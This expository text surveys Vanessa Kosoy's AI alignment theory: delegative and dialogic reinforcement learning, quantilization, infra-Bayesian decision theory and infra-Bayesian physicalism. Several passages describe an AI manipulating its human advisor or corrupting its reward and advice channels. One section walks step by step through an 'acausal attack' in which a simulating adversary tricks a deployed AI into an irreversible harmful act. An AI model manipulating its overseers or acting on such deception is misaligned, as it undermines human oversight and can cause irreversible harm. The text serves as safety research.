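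The advisor must also become more careful as the horizon T gets longer. One reader of the post thought that any positive chance of falling into a trap would give linear regret. Kosoy replied that both the agent's policy and the advisor's depend on T, and that the chance goes to zero as T grows. This is mathematically valid, but a human advisor wouldn't make fewer fatal mistakes just because a designer had chosen a longer horizon.

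### Could a person be the advisor?

In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, Kosoy wrote that even the weaker of these conditions was "still unrealistic for humans in the real world."

The 2019 algorithm assumes that the advisor never makes a fatal mistake, but people make mistakes. In the example with two worlds, suppose the advisor takes the fatal action once in 10,000 rounds and the agent's hypotheses reflect this. Every action is then one the advisor sometimes takes, so every action passes the check. The agent never delegates, and half the time its first action is fatal. The check depends on the difference between a small probability and zero, which nobody could measure in a real person.

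Kosoy acknowledged that people also don't know which world they are in. Since no method can guarantee low regret without that knowledge, she proved instead that an agent in the inverse setting will eventually do as well as possible according to the advisor's beliefs, if its prior treats those beliefs as well calibrated. From the advisor's point of view, running such an agent is then as good as any other plan, though the advisor's beliefs may still be wrong.

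A third problem is that the advisor may stop being trustworthy. An AI might manipulate its advisor, or somebody might sabotage the channel between them. Kosoy calls the resulting states corrupt. In the inverse setting, she could handle them only by assuming that the advisor avoids corruption as if the agent would do its worst afterward, an assumption she considered much too strong. In DRL, it is enough to assume that the advisor never takes an action that leads from an uncorrupted state to a corrupt one. MIRI explained that the agent then keeps its reward and advice channels intact, and that the general protection against traps also covers harmful changes to the agent's code.

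The case Kosoy cared about most was using an AI to prevent a catastrophe that people can't prevent themselves. The agent can't improve on a sane advisor here. If disaster may strike on any round, every delay lowers long-run value, so a sane advisor would already be responding as well as possible. In November 2017 she relaxed the condition so that the advisor has to be sane only once the danger has passed. In her example, the way to safety is a particular string of n binary choices. The advisor recognizes the right string on reaching it but otherwise acts at random, so finding it takes on the order of 2ⁿ steps, and disaster almost certainly comes first. The agent starts with a fixed list of candidate strings and can go straight to one of them to see whether the advisor accepts it. Its probability of disaster shrinks toward zero as n grows. This is the most promising result of the series for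 alignment, since people are often better at recognizing a good plan than at finding one, though the agent's list has to include the right plan.

### Dialogue, the Hippocratic principle and the turn to foundations

Kosoy's next proposal was *dialogic reinforcement learning*, in which the AI asks the user questions instead of only watching them act. The questions are in a formal language that can describe the AI's model of the world, the user's values, and ways something might manipulate the user. Few users could read such questions, so the AI attaches an explanation in ordinary language, which the user can reject if it seems inaccurate. The aim is for the AI to do as well as possible by the user's own beliefs and values. Kosoy sketched the scheme but did not prove a theorem about it.

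An AI can manipulate people through the questions it asks them. Kosoy's proposed defence was quantilization, in which the AI picks at random from, say, the top 1% of a distribution that people trust, instead of searching for the best option. If one in a million options in that distribution is harmful, at most one in 10,000 of the AI's picks will be. This works only if useful questions are much easier to find than manipulative ones. The protection also weakens with repetition, since two rounds of picking from the top 1% can multiply the risk by 10,000. A commenter on *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* credited Kosoy with the point that a later version of DRL avoids this problem by relying on the user to judge expected utility. That approach requires the user's estimates of success to be well calibrated.

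In 2021 Kosoy proposed the *Hippocratic principle*, that an AI should not make things worse, in expectation according to the user's beliefs, than if the user handled them alone. Because the AI is compared with the user, who might enter a trap, it can satisfy the principle even where sublinear regret is impossible. But an AI that hands every decision back to the user also satisfies it, so the principle ensures that an AI is safe to run but not that it is useful.

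These proposals left gaps in the underlying theory that a better advisor would not fix. Every hypothesis in DRL contains a complete description of the advisor, so with a human advisor the problem would be nonrealizable and the regret bound would not apply. People also care about things that an AI can't observe. Kosoy addressed such values in a 2019 post on "imperceptible rewards" and, in a reply quoted in *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, still described understanding them as important. Finally, her guarantee for the inverse setting holds for any prior that includes the truth, but its speed depends on the prior, and she had no limit on the damage that a malicious hypothesis with a large share of the probability could do. In 2020 Kosoy and Alexander Appel, who had commented on drafts of the DRL paper, addressed the first gap with a theory of agents whose hypotheses describe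 only part of the world.

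## The infra-Bayesianism sequence, 2020

In August 2020, Kosoy and Appel began publishing a sequence of posts on *infra-Bayesianism*, a theory of how an agent should form beliefs and act when none of its hypotheses describes the world completely. According to Filan (2021), who interviewed Kosoy about the sequence, she was a research associate at MIRI and had spent more than 15 years in software engineering. Appel, who posts as Diffractor, had planned only a short summary of Kosoy's scattered posts on incomplete models. In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, Appel recalls that the original idea failed when examined in detail, and that Kosoy then found a more general mathematical object that included it as a special case. The work took five months. Kosoy came up with almost all the ideas and theorems, and Appel filled in the proofs from sketches and wrote the posts.

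Kosoy and Appel wanted to solve the problem of nonrealizability. Kosoy's 2017 forecaster could learn that every second bit repeats the one before it while remaining ignorant about the other bits. An agent also has to choose actions when its hypotheses leave some probabilities open, and take in new observations without undermining its own plans. Earlier work offered little help. Even for passive Bayesian forecasting, the best result Kosoy and Appel found for the nonrealizable case, by Cosma Shalizi, requires the environment to be ergodic, which roughly means that its long-run averages settle down.

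### Credal sets and the maximin rule

Suppose an urn contains red, black and yellow balls. One third are red, and the rest are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. A Bayesian has to pick a probability for yellow, perhaps 1/3, although nothing about the urn favors that number. The alternative is to use a credal set, which here contains every distribution that gives red 1/3, yellow some probability y between 0 and 2/3, and black the remaining 2/3 − y. Economists call this kind of ignorance Knightian uncertainty, and the urn is a variant of one Daniel Ellsberg made famous in 1961. Models that replace a single probability with a set have a long history, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* explains.

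Credal sets are also useful when frequencies never settle. If the share of heads in a long series of coin tosses keeps drifting between 40% and 60%, no single probability describes the coin, but the set of all probabilities from 40% to 60% does.

Let f be a payoff between 0 and 1 that depends on what happens. The lower expectation of f under a credal set C is its expected value under the least favourable distribution in the set:

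E_C(f) = min { E_μ(f) : μ in C }

This formula explains why a credal set is closed and convex. The expected payoff under a mixture of two distributions lies between their expected payoffs, so adding mixtures to the set never lowers the minimum. Adding limit points doesn't lower it either. Two sets that differ only by such mixtures and limit points lead to the same decisions, so it makes sense to treat them as one belief.

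Under the maximin rule, the agent chooses the policy with the highest lower expectation. Kosoy and Appel describe this as a game against "Murphy", an imagined adversary named after Murphy's law, who sees the agent's policy and then picks the worst distribution that the hypothesis allows.

Suppose you have to bet on red or black before someone draws a ball. You win 1 if the ball is yellow or the colour you chose. A bet on black has an expected payoff of (2/3 − y) + y, which is 2/3 whatever y is. A bet on red has an expected payoff of 1/3 + y, and Murphy will set y to 0, leaving 1/3. Under the maximin rule, you therefore bet on black.

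### Why updating needs a constant

Suppose someone draws a ball and tells you only that it isn't yellow, and you can still choose your bet. The obvious way to update a credal set is to apply Bayes' rule to each distribution separately. The probability of red then becomes (1/3)/(1 − y), and that of black becomes (2/3 − y)/(1 − y). If y was 0, these are 1/3 and 2/3. If y was 2/3, there were no black balls, so red is certain. The worst case is now 1/3 for red and 0 for black, so the maximin rule switches to red.

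This agent is dynamically inconsistent: its later choices conflict with the plan it first considered best. Before the draw, it values a plan to bet on black at 2/3 and a plan to bet on red at 1/3. It would pay nearly 1/3 to stop itself from switching after an announcement that it knew might come.

The separate updates discard the yellow payoff. In an urn with no black balls, a bet on black can't win once yellow is ruled out, but two thirds of the balls in that urn are yellow and would have paid 1, so it was never a bad urn for someone betting on black. Murphy can exploit it only because Bayes' rule leaves out that payoff.

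Kosoy and Appel keep that money in the calculation. For each distribution, their update deletes the part that the observation ruled out and leaves the remaining probabilities unchanged, so they may add up to less than 1. Mathematicians call such an unnormalized distribution a measure. The update then adds a constant b, equal to the expected payoff from the deleted part. In the urn, the measure assigns 1/3 to red and 2/3 − y to black, and b is y. A bet on black is still worth (2/3 − y) + y = 2/3, and a bet on red is still worth 1/3 + y, or 1/3 in the worst case.

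| | Bet on black | Bet on red |
|---|---|---|
| Before the draw | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| After "not yellow", updating each distribution separately | 0 | 1/3 |
| After "not yellow", infra-Bayesian update | 2/3 | 1/3 |

To keep to its plan, the agent has to let its decision depend on money it can no longer win, which one might object to.

### Infradistributions and the update rule

An infradistribution is a closed convex set of pairs (m, b), where m is a measure and b is a constant. Its lower expectation is

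E(f) = min { m(f) + b : (m, b) in the set }

where m(f) is the sum of the payoffs weighted by m. A credal set is the special case in which every m adds up to 1 and every b is 0. Kosoy and Appel also require that a payoff of 0 everywhere has value 0 and a payoff of 1 everywhere has value 1, which replaces the usual requirement that probabilities add up to 1. (Their full definition allows measures with negative parts, but these appear only in intermediate steps.) They then add every pair that would never change a worst case. After this, any two different infradistributions disagree about the value of at least one payoff, so the mathematics doesn't distinguish between beliefs that could never affect a decision.

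An infradistribution can also be described without sets, as a rule that assigns a value to every payoff. For an ordinary probability distribution the rule is linear, so the value of a half-and-half mixture of two payoffs is the average of their values. For an infradistribution the rule is concave, so the mixture can be worth more than that average. In the urn example, a ticket that pays 1 only on black and a ticket that pays 1 only on yellow each have a lower expectation of 0. Half of each ticket together pays 1/2 whenever the ball isn't red, so the expectation is 1/3 whatever the mix of black and yellow balls. Much of probability theory carries over because the main change is from linearity to concavity.

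The general update rule needs two inputs, the event A that the agent observed and the payoff g that it would have received if A had not happened. Write ⟨f, g⟩ for a payoff that equals f if A happens and g if it doesn't. Then

E(f | A, g) = (E⟨f, g⟩ − E⟨0, g⟩) / (E⟨1, g⟩ − E⟨0, g⟩)

For the urn, A is "not yellow" and g is 1. A bet on black gives E⟨f, g⟩ = 2/3. E⟨0, g⟩ is 0, because Murphy can choose an urn with no yellow balls, and E⟨1, g⟩ is 1. The result is 2/3, as before. If the agent believes a single distribution, g adds the same amount to every term and cancels out, so the agent can ignore g and use ordinary conditional probability.

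The payoff g depends on what the agent would have done in the situation that didn't arise. Kosoy and Appel illustrate the point with a fair coin. You see how it lands, say "heads" or "tails", and get a reward from one of two environments, but you have no idea which:

- COPY pays 1 if you name the side that came up and 0 otherwise.
- REVERSE HEADS pays 0.5 if the coin lands tails, whatever you say. If it lands heads, it pays 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

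Suppose the coin lands heads, and you would have said "tails" if it had landed tails. If you look only at the heads branch, the two answers seem equally good, since each earns 1 in one environment and 0 in the other. But the tails branch also contributes 0.5 to your expected reward in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. Saying "heads" would bring the totals to 1 and 0.25, while saying "tails" would bring them to 0.5 and 0.75. You should say "tails", because its worst case is 0.5 rather than 0.25.

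If you had mistakenly planned to say "heads" on tails, the contributions would be 0 and 0.25. Saying "heads" now would guarantee 0.25 and saying "tails" would guarantee 0. The right answer changes with the plan for tails, so an infra-Bayesian agent has to remember its policy for situations that never happened.

The economists Gilboa and Schmeidler had already published an equivalent of the sequence's dynamically consistent update rule, which Kosoy and Appel believed in 2020 was new. Their 1991 paper, *Updating Ambiguous Beliefs*, derived several update rules from axioms for people who have no unique prior. Kosoy acknowledged in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* that the infra-Bayesian rule is equivalent to theirs but expressed in different mathematical language. Gilboa and Schmeidler stated the rule in terms of preferences between payoffs. Someone who has learned A should prefer f to f′ exactly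 if they would earlier have preferred ⟨f, g⟩ to ⟨f′, g⟩, where ⟨f, g⟩ pays f if A is true and g otherwise. The more original part of the sequence is therefore its connection to reinforcement learning.

### From distributions to laws

So far the agent's choices have affected its payoff but not the probabilities. In reinforcement learning they affect both. Kosoy and Appel rejected the natural definition of a hypothesis for this setting, a set of environments from which Murphy picks one, because different sets can be impossible to tell apart.

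For example, suppose the agent chooses action 0 or action 1 and then sees outcome X or Y. The hypothesis contains one environment that always produces X and another that always produces Y. A third environment produces X after action 0 and Y after action 1. Adding it to the hypothesis gives Murphy no new options, because either outcome was already possible after either action, so no policy could reveal whether the hypothesis includes it.

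Kosoy and Appel therefore define a hypothesis directly by what can happen under each policy. A *law*, which they called a belief function in 2020, assigns to each policy π a set Λ(π) of possible distributions over complete histories. (In the general case, it is a set of measures with added constants.) The agent picks the policy whose worst case is best:

max over π of min { E_μ(U) : μ in Λ(π) }

Here U is the agent's utility. A law must satisfy several technical conditions, the most interesting of which is that changes to the agent's policy in the very distant future have only a small effect on the present. *Belief Functions and Decision Theory*, the third post in the sequence, uses this condition to prove that a best policy exists. The condition permits a predictor who rewards the agent today for what it will do over the next 100 rounds, but not one who rewards it only if it will behave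 the same way forever.

An agent can have a prior over many laws and update it with a counterpart of Bayes' rule. Where Bayes' rule uses the probability that a hypothesis assigned to the observation, the counterpart uses the denominator of the update formula, which measures how much the agent's guaranteed total can vary with how well it does after the observation.

In infra-Bayesianism, an agent learns a collection of laws if, for every law in the collection that the true environment satisfies, its expected utility eventually matches or exceeds what that law guarantees. Regret is the shortfall from that guarantee. Suppose an environment gives a reward of 1 on even rounds for repeating the previous observation, and does something too complicated to model on odd rounds. A law that describes only the even rounds guarantees an average reward of 0.5 per round. A more detailed law might add that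 some known action always yields at least 0.2 on odd rounds, which raises the guarantee to 0.6. If both laws are true, an agent that has learned them will average at least 0.6, even without a complete model of the environment.

In the sequence's approach to nonrealizability, the true environment doesn't need to be among the agent's hypotheses, as long as it satisfies some useful ones. The 2020 posts define this kind of learning, but results about how fast an agent can do it came later.

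### Newcomb's problem as a law

Because a law can assign different outcomes to different policies, it can describe environments that depend on what the agent would do. The standard example in philosophy is Newcomb's problem. A reliable predictor shows you a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box. You may take both or only the opaque box. The opaque box contains $1,000,000 if the predictor expected you to take only that box, and is empty otherwise. The predictor makes its prediction before you choose.

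With a perfect predictor, the law assigns each policy a single possible outcome, $1,000,000 for taking one box and $1,000 for taking both, so the agent takes one box.

A learning agent usually works with environments that react to its actions, though, and in such an environment the opaque box is already either full or empty when the agent acts. If the problem is represented as two environments, one with each prediction built in, the maximin rule gives the wrong answer. Taking only the opaque box could leave the agent with nothing, while taking both guarantees $1,000.

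Kosoy and Appel correct this with what they call the Nirvana trick, a rule that the agent receives infinite reward if it ever acts differently from the environment's built-in prediction.

| | Prediction: one box | Prediction: both boxes | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | infinite | $1,000,000 |
| Take both boxes | infinite | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Murphy chooses the worst environment for the agent, so he never chooses one in which the prediction is wrong. The agent therefore never gets the infinite reward and doesn't plan to pursue it. This works only if, for every policy, Murphy can choose at least one environment without the infinite reward. If a policy tosses a coin, the agent has a 50% chance of contradicting either prediction, so its expected reward is infinite whatever Murphy does. Kosoy and Appel therefore allow only deterministic policies. An agent can still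 use a coin or a random number generator, but these count as part of the environment and may be biased or predictable.

The same device handles counterfactual mugging, a problem in which updating seems to do harm. A predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks you for $100. On heads, it gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts you would have paid on tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of (10,000 − 100)/2 = $4,950. After seeing tails, an agent that no longer considers the heads branch will keep its $100. The infra-Bayesian agent pays because it keeps the heads payoff in its calculation as a constant.

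Decision theorists had already proposed updateless decision theory (UDT), in which an agent follows whatever policy would have looked best before it observed anything. The infra-Bayesian agent reaches the same decision while still updating on what it sees. A reader of *Infra-Bayesianism Distillation* (2022) asked why not combine ordinary Bayesianism with UDT instead. The main reason, according to the reply, is realizability, since UDT alone doesn't help an agent whose hypotheses are all false.

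The Nirvana trick can fail when the agent has no chance to prove the predictor wrong. In a variant of Newcomb's problem, both boxes are transparent. The first always contains $1, and a perfect predictor puts $100 in the second if you would take only the second on seeing it full. Suppose your policy is to take only the second box if it is full and both boxes if it is empty. Murphy can choose an environment where the prediction is that you always take both. The second box is then empty, so you take both and collect $1. Because you never see the second box full, you can't contradict the prediction and get the infinite reward. Your policy's worst case is therefore no better than that of always taking both boxes.

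The trick works again if the predictor makes even rare mistakes, because you then have some chance of seeing a full box, and any chance of an infinite reward has infinite expected value. For perfect predictors, Kosoy and Appel suggest either treating infinitely small probabilities of Nirvana as if they were positive or dropping the environments and using the law directly.

An infinite reward also complicates many of the definitions, so Kosoy and Appel considered replacing it with the maximum ordinary reward, 1, forever. This makes the mathematics neater but covers fewer problems. It can fail in problems like Derek Parfit's hitchhiker, in which you are dying in a desert and a driver who predicts people with 99% accuracy will rescue you only if he expects you to pay him afterward. Suppose dying is worth 0, being rescued and paying 0.4, and being rescued and not paying 0.5. A policy of paying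 should be worth 0.99 × 0.4 = 0.396. But if Murphy picks the environment in which the driver expects you not to pay, you are rescued only 1% of the time. Nirvana worth 1 then adds only 0.01 to your expected utility, so Murphy chooses that environment. Not paying is worth 0.005 there, so you still pay, but the margin is tiny and has almost nothing to do with the real stakes. In slightly different problems of this kind, you would choose wrongly.

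Appel later wrote that the Nirvana trick, once a "weird hack that happens to work", now followed naturally from the most elegant version of the mathematics. Kosoy still counted the treatment of Newcomb's problem among the main reasons to prefer infra-Bayesianism. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, she wrote that she didn't see how other approaches to nonrealizability could reproduce that treatment.

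### Is the maximin rule too pessimistic?

An agent that always plans for the worst case might seem too cautious to do anything useful. A reader of the opening post raised this concern with the example of an agent choosing between the levers of a gambling machine while a meteor could crash through the ceiling at any moment. Such an agent might consider only the meteor when choosing a lever.

The infra-Bayesianism sequence answers that Murphy has to respect the agent's prior. Suppose the agent gives 95% to a law under which the machine works normally and 5% to one under which anything can happen, including the meteor. Under the first law, lever 1 guarantees 0.6 and lever 2 guarantees 0.5. Under the second, the agent may die whichever lever it pulls, so both are worth 0. Weighted by the prior, the levers are worth 0.57 and 0.475, so the agent picks lever 1, as it would if it had never considered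 meteors. A law that makes every action equally good or equally bad has no effect on the decision.

The reader pointed out that some actions, such as saying a tearful goodbye, keep their value even if a meteor is coming. Suppose a phone call to your parents is worth 0.1 if the meteor comes. Under the prior above, this adds 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005 to the value of calling, so the agent will call only if it loses less than about 0.005 by doing so in the normal case. That seems reasonable. But the authors conceded that if the agent has a single law that leaves the meteor completely open, Murphy will always send it, and the agent will spend its time on goodbyes.

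Whether the agent behaves sensibly therefore depends on which uncertainties its prior expresses as probabilities and which it leaves to Murphy. The maximin rule doesn't determine this division, so someone still has to find a prior that divides them correctly, which is at least as hard as finding a good prior for a Bayesian agent.

Kosoy and Appel also note that the worst case is a lower bound, and the agent will do better if nobody is working against it. But it may do worse than a less cautious agent would. In the urn, a bet on black earns 2/3 on average. If there are no black balls, a bet on red would have won every time, so the cautious agent earns 1/3 less than it could have. Whether caution is worthwhile depends on how much one trusts guesses about the urn.

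Other rules for decisions under Knightian uncertainty include the Hurwicz rule, which averages the best and worst cases, and Leonard Savage's minimax regret rule, which minimizes the largest amount by which the agent could fall short of the best choice. Asked about alternatives, the authors replied that some can be rewritten as worst-case rules, so adopting maximin excludes fewer of them than it appears to.

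A more principled defence would derive the maximin rule from conditions that any sensible agent should meet. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern did this for expected utility in the 1940s. In 1989 Gilboa and Schmeidler did it for maximin over a credal set, but one of their axioms is uncertainty aversion, which requires a person who is indifferent between two gambles to like a mixture of them at least as much as either one. A critic who finds maximin too cautious can reject that axiom.

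Kosoy later conjectured that the infra-Bayesian rule has its own axiomatic characterization. Harfe, a commenter on the AI Alignment Forum, replied to one of her posts on the subject that even the ordinary Bayesian version of such a theorem has subtleties. Kosoy regards theorems of this kind as evidence that an idea is useful, but gives more weight to whether the idea leads to a rich and practical body of theory. By that standard, the best answer to the pessimism objection would be strong results about learning, and the 2020 sequence had few of them.

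### Follow-up posts to 2023

The posts were hard to read. One reviewer called the sequence a favourite among that year's work on the foundations of agency but admitted to not understanding it. In January 2021 adamShimi published a plainer summary, describing the original as very dense and almost like a textbook. The index page, *Infra-Bayesianism*, eventually listed nine main posts and fifteen posts of proofs. Kosoy and Appel now direct newcomers to Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* (2025), because their own posts use notation they have since abandoned.

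Several follow-ups extended the theory of infradistributions. In *Less Basic Inframeasure Theory*, Kosoy and Appel introduced an optimistic counterpart, the ultradistribution, which uses the best case instead of the worst. They also proved a version of disintegration, the operation that splits a joint distribution over two quantities into a distribution for the first and conditional distributions for the second. A post from March 2021 connected infradistributions to domain theory, a branch of mathematics that computer scientists use to give precise meanings to recursive programs. In April 2021, *The Many Faces of Infra-Beliefs* described four ways to represent a hypothesis and showed how to translate between them so that every route gives the same result. Appel also wrote exercises from which a reader could rebuild much of the theory.

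Infra-Bayesian logic combines infra-Bayesianism with formal logic. In ordinary logic, a predicate such as "is red" corresponds to the set of red things. In infra-Bayesian logic, it corresponds to an infradistribution. Kosoy hopes the logic will provide a compact language for describing complicated environments. As of 2023, technical difficulties had kept her from fully defining the most natural version. A simpler version was complete but seemed less suited to reinforcement learning. There were only hints that reasoning in infra-Bayesian logic might take less computation than reasoning in ordinary logic.

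In 2023 Appel turned from uncertainty about the world to uncertainty about goals. An infrafunction does for utility functions roughly what an infradistribution does for probabilities. The agent has a set of possible utility functions and judges each plan by its lowest score under any of them. Suppose plan A scores 10 and plan B scores 0 under one utility function, and the scores are reversed under another. Each plan scores 0 in the worst case, but choosing between them by coin toss scores 5 on average under both functions. The agent therefore has a reason to randomize, which an agent that maximizes a single utility function never has.

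Some existing proposals turn out to be special cases. Nash bargaining, a rule for dividing gains between two parties, maximizes the product of their utilities u and v. This is the same as maximizing the square root of the product, which can be written as a worst case:

√(uv) = min over w > 0 of (wu + v/w)/2

Quantilization, which Kosoy had earlier proposed as a safeguard against manipulative questions, also fits the infra-Bayesian framework. Suppose Murphy can add hidden harms to the options, as long as the average harm over the trusted distribution stays small. If the agent always picks one rare option, Murphy can concentrate all the harm on that option, so the agent has a reason to pick at random among the good ones.

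## Infra-Bayesian physicalism, 2021

The laws of the 2020 sequence describe histories of an agent's actions and observations, so they treat the agent as separate from the world. Kosoy and Appel's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2021) instead treats the agent as a program that the universe may or may not run. In infra-Bayesian physicalism (IBP), hypotheses describe the universe and the computations it runs, and the agent uses them to work out whether and where it exists. Kosoy and Appel call this "naturalized induction", the problem Soares and Fallenstein posed in 2014 of how an agent should learn about a world that contains it.

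### Cartesian privilege

Physicists call a theory simple if its equations for particles or fields are short. AIXI instead rates a hypothesis by the length of the program that predicts the agent's own inputs, such as the brightness of each pixel in its camera. The laws of physics don't specify which lump of matter is the camera, so the program also needs a *bridge rule*, which locates the agent in the universe and translates between physical states and the agent's observations and actions. Kosoy and Appel think the bridge rule is probably longer than the laws of physics.

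This Cartesian privilege, the special place the agent gives its own actions and observations, leads to strange beliefs. One example is the hypothesis that physics works normally until every pixel of the agent's camera goes black, after which some constant of nature doubles. "Every pixel is black" is a very short description of an observation, so an AIXI-like agent has to take seriously the possibility that covering its camera with a towel would double the constant. But a camera is complicated to describe in terms of particles, so a law of nature that singled it out would be extremely long. According to Marcus Ogren's *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025), solving the problem of privilege was the main motivation for IBP.

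A Cartesian agent also takes its own existence for granted, so it can't count a theory's ability to explain that existence as evidence. People can use this kind of evidence. For example, evolution explains how we came to exist, which gives us a reason to believe the theory and its predictions, such as that heavy use of antibiotics will produce resistant bacteria.

Kosoy and Appel argue that the extra length of a bridge rule can hinder practical algorithms much more than a defender of AIXI might suggest. For a predictor, a kilobyte of extra length adds at most about a kilobyte's worth of mistakes. But for one well-studied learning algorithm, the known guarantee needs a horizon that grows with the square of the information to be learned, so twice as much information takes four times as long. In some environments the time grows exponentially. An agent that has to guess a password of n binary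 digits needs on the order of 2ⁿ attempts, so 20 extra digits make the task about a million times longer.

### The acausal attack

The most alarming consequence of Cartesian privilege is a version of the daemon problem that Christiano raised in 2016. Kosoy and Appel describe it with two superintelligent agents, Kappa and Mu. Kappa is a Cartesian AI deployed in our universe. Mu lives in a purely hypothetical universe and wants to influence ours.

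1. Mu runs simulations of Kappa's surroundings. Kappa can't tell in advance whether it is in our universe or in one of these simulations.
2. Mu arranges the simulation so that Kappa's inputs are easy to locate in Mu's universe. The simulation hypothesis then needs a much shorter bridge rule than the true one.
3. Because Kappa favours short hypotheses, it becomes almost certain that it is in the simulation.
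4. At a moment Mu has chosen, the simulation departs from what happens in our universe. Kappa, acting on the false forecast, does something irreversible that benefits Mu.

The attack is "acausal" because nothing travels between the two universes. Mu affects Kappa only through Kappa's reasoning about what Mu would do, so the attack requires Kappa to predict Mu's motives in some detail.

If the shorter bridge rule saves 500 bits, the simulation hypothesis starts out 2⁵⁰⁰ times as probable as the true hypothesis. This advantage comes entirely from the bridge rules, so it would disappear for an agent that didn't need them.

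### Beliefs about physics and programs

An IBP agent has beliefs about both the physical world and what programs output. It can't run every program, so it is uncertain about mathematics as well as physics.

Kosoy and Appel use the term "computational universe", written y, for a complete list of the outputs of all the programs under consideration. The output for 7 × 9 might be 63 in one list and 42 in another, and at most one list is entirely correct. Γ is the set of all such lists. Φ is the set of possible physical states. It may differ between hypotheses, since one theory may describe atoms and another fields.

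A hypothesis Θ is an infradistribution over pairs (y, x), where y is a list from Γ and x is a state from Φ. Kosoy and Appel write it in a mirror-image form suited to losses, which the agent tries to minimize. Θ is then a closed convex set of *contributions*, which are measures with total weight at most 1. If Θ contains a contribution, it also contains every contribution with smaller weights. The agent judges a loss by its highest expected value over Θ, which is again the worst case.

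### The bridge transform

Θ describes how physics and programs might be related but doesn't directly specify which programs the universe runs. The *bridge transform* extracts that information by adding a third item to each pair, a set α of lists that are all compatible with what happens in the physical world. If every list in α gives 63 for 7 × 9, the universe runs that computation. If the lists disagree about the answer, nothing in the universe depends on it. In that case, Ogren explains, nobody ever typed 7 × 9 into a working calculator or arranged 63 objects in a 7 by 9 grid.

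The bridge transform of Θ, written Br(Θ), is the set of all contributions θ over triples (y, α, x) that meet two conditions:

(1) supp θ ⊆ elΓ × Φ

(2) pr χ (s × id)∗ θ ∈ Θ, for every function s from Γ to Γ

The symbols mean the following:

- supp θ is the set of triples to which θ gives positive weight.
- elΓ is the set of pairs (y, α) in which y is a member of α. Condition 1 therefore requires the list of actual outputs to be compatible with the physical world.
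- s is any rule that replaces lists with other lists. (s × id)∗ applies it to the y in each triple, leaves α and x as they were, and moves the weight along with y.
- χ deletes the weight of any triple whose new y is outside α.
- pr drops α, which leaves weights on pairs (y, x) that one can compare with Θ.

Under condition 2, if you change the outputs of programs in any way α permits, the hypothesis must still allow the result. If changing some output would contradict the hypothesis, α must rule out that change. In that case the physical world depends on the output, so the universe runs the program.

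### One program and two universes

Suppose there is one program, which outputs 0 or 1, and the agent has no idea which. In universe 1, a lamp lights up exactly when the output is 1. In universe 2, the lamp is always on. If the output is 1 and the lamp is on, α is either {1}, which means the program runs, or {0, 1}, which means it doesn't.

In universe 1, α can't be {0, 1}, because that set would permit changing the output to 0. The change gives "output 0, lamp on", which the hypothesis forbids. If α is {1}, the same change falls outside α, so χ deletes its weight. The result is a contribution with no weight anywhere, which every hypothesis allows. Universe 1 must therefore run the program.

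In universe 2, α can be {0, 1}, because the lamp is on regardless of the output. But α can also be {1}, for the same reason as before. The bridge transform allows that universe 2 might not run the program, but it never rules out that it does.

Intermediate cases work as one would hope. Suppose the lamp lights with probability 90% if the output is 1 and 30% if it is 0. Kosoy and Appel prove that the highest probability the bridge transform allows for "the program doesn't run" is

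1 − d

where d is the total variation distance between the two distributions, here 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. The answer is 40%. This matches a lamp that consults the program 60% of the time and otherwise ignores it, lighting up at random in three cases out of four.

None of this works with ordinary probabilities. When a reader asked why, Kosoy replied that under the bridge transform of a Bayesian hypothesis, roughly speaking, every program is always running. If an agent knows that 2 + 2 is 4, no other answer is compatible with its beliefs, so the universe always counts as running 2 + 2. Whether the universe is running a program has an interesting answer only if the agent has Knightian uncertainty about the program's output.

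A fact counts as physically manifest whenever the agent's hypothesis includes it, which raises doubt about whether there is an objective answer to which computations a universe runs. Kosoy and Appel tentatively answer that the agent's beliefs are themselves part of the physical world. Once the agent has learned a fact about a program, the state of its own machinery depends on that fact. They did not develop this answer into a theory, although an AI and its user would need to agree on which computations are running to pursue the same goal.

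### Values and decisions

An IBP agent can't define its values in terms of physical states, because each hypothesis has its own set of them. An AI built to make paperclips might come to model the world as quantum fields, and the equations for fields have no term for paperclips. A rule for finding paperclips among the fields would be another bridge rule, with the same weaknesses. Kosoy and Appel instead take what they call a computationalist position, in which value belongs to the computations that physical processes carry out. The agent's loss is therefore a function L(y, α) of what programs output and which of them run.

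To specify an agent that values diamonds, the designer first picks a theory of physics in which "diamond" can be defined. A diamond then exists if the universe runs the part of the theory's simulation that contains that diamond. Kosoy and Appel think human values are similar, since most concern people and relationships and could be defined by a "theory of people" implicit in our brains. They had no method for theories of physics that involve chance.

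Because the loss function L doesn't refer to anyone's sensors or limbs, a person and an AI can share it. Even defining "the same values" is difficult for Cartesian agents, since each agent's rewards depend on its own actions and observations.

For each policy, the agent considers only the possibilities in which its own source code follows that policy, and finds the worst expected loss among them. It then picks the policy with the lowest worst-case expected loss. The code has to follow the policy only when the agent's memories are real, meaning that the universe actually ran the earlier steps the agent remembers. Without this restriction, the agent would have to plan for copies of itself that somebody had created with false memories. It could then never learn anything, because learning depends on trusting one's memory.

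Kosoy and Appel proved that IBP agrees with the 2020 theory for a selfish agent in an environment that reacts only to the actions the agent takes. The two theories can differ when a predictor simulates the agent, as in Newcomb's problem, because a selfish physicalist counts the simulated experience as its own.

IBP hypotheses need no bridge rules, so an attacker like Mu loses the advantage that bridge rules gave it. Acausal attacks are still possible. Kosoy and Appel expected that an algorithm could resist them by requiring some agreement among hypotheses, but they had no regret bound to support this.

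### The monotonicity principle

Because the bridge transform never rules out that a program is running, it has an unpleasant effect on the agent's values. Suppose one program simulates a person suffering, with a loss of 10 if it runs anywhere and 0 if it doesn't. Another simulates a happy person, with a loss of 0 if it runs and 5 if it doesn't. The agent can run either program on its computer, and its hypothesis leaves open what happens elsewhere. These are the worst-case losses:

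| | The agent runs it | The agent doesn't run it |
|---|---|---|
| Suffering person | 10 | 10, because it may be running elsewhere |
| Happy person | 0 | 5, because it may not be running anywhere |

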